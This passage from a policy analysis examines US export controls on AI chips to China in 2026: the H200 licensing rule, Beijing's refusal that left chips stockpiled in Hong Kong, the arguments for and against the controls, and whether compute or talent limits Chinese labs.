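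Statements from the first few weeks can't settle the question. Lau, Wu and Moonshot's insiders were predicting delays that had not yet happened, and a warning given now will be a convenient excuse if a model disappoints later. The rule was also expected. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that it was coming, Nvidia had already begun to restrict rentals to Chinese customers, and Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese companies were scrambling for overseas capacity. A lab that secured extra compute in October may look unaffected for months.

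Data centres can also keep serving existing Chinese customers until 17 February while they apply for licences. Models released in early 2027 will probably have had most of their pre-training before that deadline. The first major models developed mainly under the new restrictions are unlikely to appear before the second half of 2027.

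## The H200 decision and what the chip gap implies for policy

The November rule was an American decision to keep chips from Chinese labs. But for most of 2026, Chinese labs also went without hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H200s that the US government was willing to let them buy, because the Chinese government wouldn't let the chips in.

### From the H20 to the H200

The dispute began with the H20, a weaker chip than the H200. Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion from selling H20s in China in 2024, and wrote off $5.5 billion when the US government began to require a licence for them in April 2025. The US government relented in July, but Chinese officials then told companies not to buy the chip, citing security. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), Nvidia sold no H20s after that and stopped making them.

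On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this a rule in January. It allows case-by-case approval of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second, limits that the H200 meets and Nvidia's newer chips exceed. A laboratory in the United States has to test a sample of each batch. Nvidia can ship China at most half as many H200s as it has shipped to American customers, and the Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The chips travel from Taiwan through the United States, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff.

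Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Brookings describes the idea more bluntly as getting Chinese companies hooked on Nvidia's second-best chips so that they wouldn't develop their own. That strategy was in doubt from the start. On the day the bureau released the rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the H200.

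### 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

By May, Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but none had received a chip. Every purchase also needed approval from China's state planning agency. In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). A week later, Kessler told Congress that shipments were still "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

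ByteDance and Tencent received the first sizeable deliveries in August, about 10,000 H200s each. Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

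The numbers shrink at each step:

| | H200s |
|---|---|
| US licences, if ten companies each got the reported maximum | 1 million |
| Stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 |
| Chinese companies' requests | more than 400,000 |
| Beijing's planned approvals | fewer than 200,000 |
| Sold to China by 25 October | about 80,000 |

The figure for requests is based on *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026), which reports that 200,000 was less than half of what the companies had asked for. The last figure assumes a price of $30,000 per chip. Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). If those sales had included the whole Hong Kong stockpile, each chip would have cost only $4,000, so most of the stockpile was probably still unsold.

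The stockpile is large by Chinese standards. It provides 600,000 H100e, about two thirds of what Epoch AI expects from all the Ascends Huawei makes in 2026. It also contains some 85 million gigabytes of HBM, the part that Chinese chipmakers most lack. If each Ascend has 96 gigabytes, that is nearly four times the HBM in the 240,000 Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish with Chinese HBM this year. McGuire points out that the US bans the export of HBM sold on its own.

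On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She didn't say why or whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. The halt costs the company little, because its forecast of $108 billion in revenue for the quarter didn't count on any from Chinese data centres.

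### Why Beijing turned the chips away

Beijing made the decision, not the labs, so the refusal doesn't show that Chinese labs have enough chips. They asked for more than twice as many H200s as Beijing would allow. Companies that expect rationing often ask for more than they need, but prices also point to a real shortage. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, while hundreds of thousands of the same chips sat in Hong Kong.

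ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful product that US rules allow. At list price, the cards would cost over $35 billion, about a third of what the three companies could spend on all capital investment in 2026. Liu reports in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* that Chinese companies were struggling to find enough computing power for their chatbots and agents. The three companies would not spend that much on workstation cards if they had enough dedicated AI accelerators.

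The Chinese government has different aims from the labs. Officials feared that large imports of American chips would hold back the domestic chip industry, and they also cited cybersecurity. Brookings compares this to the early 2000s, when China kept out Visa and Mastercard, although their networks were better, so that its own network, UnionPay, could develop. Merchants put up with worse service for years, and UnionPay eventually became as good as its foreign rivals. The comparison is imperfect, because UnionPay, unlike Chinese chipmakers, could improve without buying machines that foreign governments refused to sell.

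Beijing also had reason to doubt that the supply would last. Washington had reversed its policy on the H20 more than once, and a lab that built its software around the H200 might have lost access in the same way.

McGuire thought Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That was reasonable in December 2025, when the refusal seemed to have worked. But Beijing then restricted the H200 too. It could have been holding out for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but the US trade representative said chip controls weren't a major topic when Trump and Xi met in May. A simpler explanation for both refusals is that Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers.

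The exception Beijing made in July is better evidence of what the labs need. Officials would allow H200s for training but wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference, and buyers had to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't do. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as a way to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck". The government badly wanted to keep American chips out, but it could ask the labs for their figures and evidently accepted that they needed more good chips for training.

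### The case for keeping the controls

McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. He therefore sees computing power as the only important American advantage, which selling chips would give away. He calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would provide more compute than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared them equally, each could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest one then operating.

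The January rule capped H200 sales to China at 50 percent of sales to American customers, which made three million unrealistic. By McGuire's figures, Nvidia made about 2.25 million AI chips in 2024 and 900,000 chips of the H200's generation in 2025. Even if all had been H200s sold to American customers, the cap would have allowed fewer than 1.6 million for China. Many were other models or went to other countries, so the real limit was much lower. His warning applies better to unrestricted sales than to the policy Washington adopted.

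McGuire's date of 2028 also depends on counting only Huawei. All Chinese designers together may supply 1.4 to 1.9 million H100e in 2026, after more than doubling their chip output. If they doubled output again, they would reach about three million in 2027. That would be difficult, because foreign factories make over a quarter of these chips and Huawei's stock of foreign memory is running out. So McGuire's estimate is still plausible. His main point also holds for smaller sales, because each H200 would replace about two of the Ascends that Huawei can't make fast enough.

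### The case against the controls

Critics say the controls create a protected market for Huawei. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips have to buy Huawei's, and their engineers fix Huawei's software, which makes its chips more attractive to other customers. Huang has long opposed giving up the Chinese market and called doing so "a disservice to our country" in April, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang sells these chips, but people with no stake in Nvidia make the same argument. Brookings quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks large H200 purchases could slow the adoption of Chinese chips and weaken developers' incentive to write software for them.

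Much of what happened in 2026 fits this argument. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 55 percent in 2025. By July 2026, Chinese suppliers held more than half. Meituan finished a very large training run, almost certainly on Huawei chips. DeepSeek published its software for running models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Its engineers would have had less reason to write it if they could have bought as many Nvidia chips as they wanted.

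But selling more H200s probably wouldn't have prevented this. The US government offered them, and Beijing protected Huawei's market on its own. If Triolo is right about what H200s would do to Chinese chipmakers, Beijing has good reason to keep refusing them. Brookings also thinks Nvidia won't regain its old dominance. If so, the criticism of the 2022 to 2025 controls may be fair and still not be a reason to lift them now.

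Huawei has plenty of customers. Chinese buyers wanted at least 1.5 million more AI chips in 2026 than Chinese designers could supply. The Hong Kong stockpile would have replaced roughly 1.2 million Ascends in computing power, which is less than that shortfall, so Chinese chipmakers could still have sold everything they made, though perhaps at lower prices. The controls mainly give Huawei the attention of good engineers. That matters more in the long run than in 2026, since better software can't produce more memory or wafers. SMIC is already running at 98 percent of capacity, according to an analyst at the bank Maybank.

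Brookings goes further and argues that Chinese companies don't need American chips because they can design models and chips around the restrictions. The same article concedes that the labs would gladly use more American compute and that lacking it has left their models months behind. The July exception and the orders for workstation cards also count against the claim. Companies may be able to manage without Nvidia, but they were still paying a great deal for its chips.

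Another worry is that countries outside China will turn to Huawei if American rules make Nvidia's chips hard to buy. For now, Huawei has few chips to export, since every Ascend it sells abroad leaves a Chinese customer waiting longer. This could change if Chinese production catches up with demand.

### Inference first, pre-training last

The chip gap affects some kinds of work much more than others. Inference is moving to Chinese chips first because Huawei's disadvantage is smallest there. Reinforcement learning can follow fairly soon, since the model spends much of that stage generating answers, which is inference. Pre-training the best models will probably move last. It needs the most computation and the largest clusters, and a lab won't want to risk its next flagship model on unfamiliar hardware.

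Experiments compete for chips with customer service and large training runs. Suppose a lab has 20,000 H100s and uses 10,000 to serve customers, 6,000 for its next large training run and 4,000 for experiments. Demand then rises by 30 percent. If the lab neither turns customers away nor delays the run, it has to take 3,000 chips from its experiments, which lose three quarters of their compute. Its current products still look fine, but its models a year later contain fewer new ideas.

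Chinese inference chips can reverse this. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has slightly more memory bandwidth than an H100, so about 13,000 of them could, on paper, take over generating answers for all the lab's customers. The lab would then have 14,000 H100s for experiments instead of 1,000, without having trained anything on a Chinese chip.

This makes it hard to control training without controlling inference. An H20, a workstation card or an Ascend that serves customers frees a better chip for research. But the effect lasts only as long as the lab has good Nvidia chips to free. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would write them off after five years, and on that schedule the H800s labs bought in 2023 would be due for replacement in 2028.

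### After the memory shortage

By 2028, the main problem for Chinese chipmakers may have changed from scarce memory to weak chips. If Epoch AI's forecast is right, Huawei will be able to make many more chips that year, but each will do far less arithmetic than one of Nvidia's.

The most useful controls would change too. While memory is scarce, blocking a shipment of smuggled HBM prevents Huawei from finishing some of its chips, and restrictions on the tools that Chinese memory makers need slow the whole industry. Once memory is plentiful, restrictions on advanced lithography and foreign foundries matter more, because they limit each chip's performance. If CXMT's yields stay poor, this change will come later.

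The difference would affect labs mostly in training. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia will lead Huawei about 100-fold in total compute in 2028 but only 32-fold in total memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating answers. A Chinese company could serve customers by running many weak chips. This would use more electricity, but China can supply it fairly easily because it generates more than twice as much as the United States. Using the same chips for one huge training run is harder because they all have to work together.

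The H200 will also become less attractive to Chinese developers. Huawei's Ascend 960 should match the H200's total processing performance (TPP). McGuire expected the 960 in late 2027, but Huawei announced in September 2026 that the first version would arrive in the first quarter of 2027. If the Ascend 970 arrives in late 2028 with twice the speed of the 960, its TPP will be about 32,000, well above the 21,000 at which American chips stop being eligible for case-by-case export approval. Washington could then keep Chinese developers interested in Nvidia only by offering Blackwell chips or something better. Supporters of sales would have to argue for giving up more of the American lead each year, while opponents would be defending a limit below the performance of chips Huawei sells in China.

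### Policy if chips bind, and if talent does

How much any of this matters depends on what limits the labs. In the earlier example, a Chinese lab matches its American rival in staff but has a twentieth of the compute. The table shows what that lab gains from a third more staff or a third more compute, depending on how easily researchers can replace chips. The Hong Kong stockpile is about a third of the compute that ChinaTalk estimated was inside China at the end of 2025.

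| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from a third more compute | Gain from a third more staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (staff easily replace chips) | 4% | 29% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 0.5 (staff hardly replace chips) | 31% | 1% |

In the bottom row, chip controls are powerful and letting in the stockpile would be a serious concession. Washington would then have good reason to focus on smuggling, rented compute and memory. Beijing's refusal would also hurt Chinese labs, and would be worthwhile only if it led to much better Chinese chips later.

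In the top row, the same chips would hardly matter, and Washington would do better to compete for researchers. It could make visas quicker and more secure for Chinese graduates of American universities, and stop treating Chinese scientists in ways that encourage them to leave. Most of the Chinese researchers who were established in the United States in 2019 have stayed, so attracting the next generation would probably help more. American labs could also try harder to keep people who have run very large training runs, because export rules don't stop a competitor from hiring them for their experience.

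The two policies don't conflict, and a government unsure whether chips or talent is the constraint could pursue both. But immigration policy that drives researchers away undermines chip controls even if chips are the constraint, because good engineers get more out of each chip. And if Liang is right that researchers learn less when they have few chips, the controls also slow the growth of Chinese talent.

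If money is the constraint, controls work more like a tax. A lab can still buy smuggled chips, but fewer for the same money. Its government could offset this with subsidies, but these would mostly raise prices while the supply of chips is fixed.

### How large a lead, and what is it worth?

Few people on either side think that the controls can hold China back forever. McGuire reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If a country's labs get more compute, they therefore move forward along the leaders' path by about

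$$12\times\frac{\ln(\text{new compute}/\text{old compute})}{\ln 4.2}\text{ months}$$

By ChinaTalk's figures, there were 1.8 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025. From that base, the Hong Kong stockpile would advance China's compute by 2.4 months, and McGuire's three million H200s would advance it by about eight. The gain in finished models would probably be smaller, since Chinese labs lag less in models than in compute. It would also happen only once, and the leaders would pull ahead again unless the sales continued and grew.

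The two sides disagree about how long the lead will last. McGuire expects China's shortage to get worse, because demand for compute grows faster than Chinese factories can add capacity. Chinese officials, in Brookings' account, see the American lead in models as temporary and expect plentiful Chinese chips to end it. Epoch AI's forecast is closer to McGuire's, with Huawei staying three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Even so, a constant lag in chips delays Chinese models in reaching a given level of ability but doesn't prevent them from reaching it.

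The value of a delay of some months depends on what happens during it. Brookings argues that the delay may not matter much, since most businesses want cheap models that are good enough, and China's AI policy stresses using models throughout the economy. This argument underrates the chip shortage, because wide use takes inference chips, and businesses can't benefit from a cheap model if they can't get access to it. Zhipu and Moonshot have both had to limit new subscriptions.

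A lead of a few months clearly helps for some abilities. If American models learn to exploit software flaws six months before Chinese open-weight models do, defenders have that time to fix the flaws before anyone can download a model that exploits them. A short lead would matter even more if AI soon did most AI research, since the leading lab could use its models to speed up its next advance. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Brookings cites, wrote that the Biden administration's worldwide chip rule seemed designed for a world in which transformative AI arrives within three to five years. If transformative AI takes 15 years instead, the controls will have delayed Chinese labs early on, when the delay was worth least, and given Huawei a decade to improve its chips and software with the help of China's best engineers.
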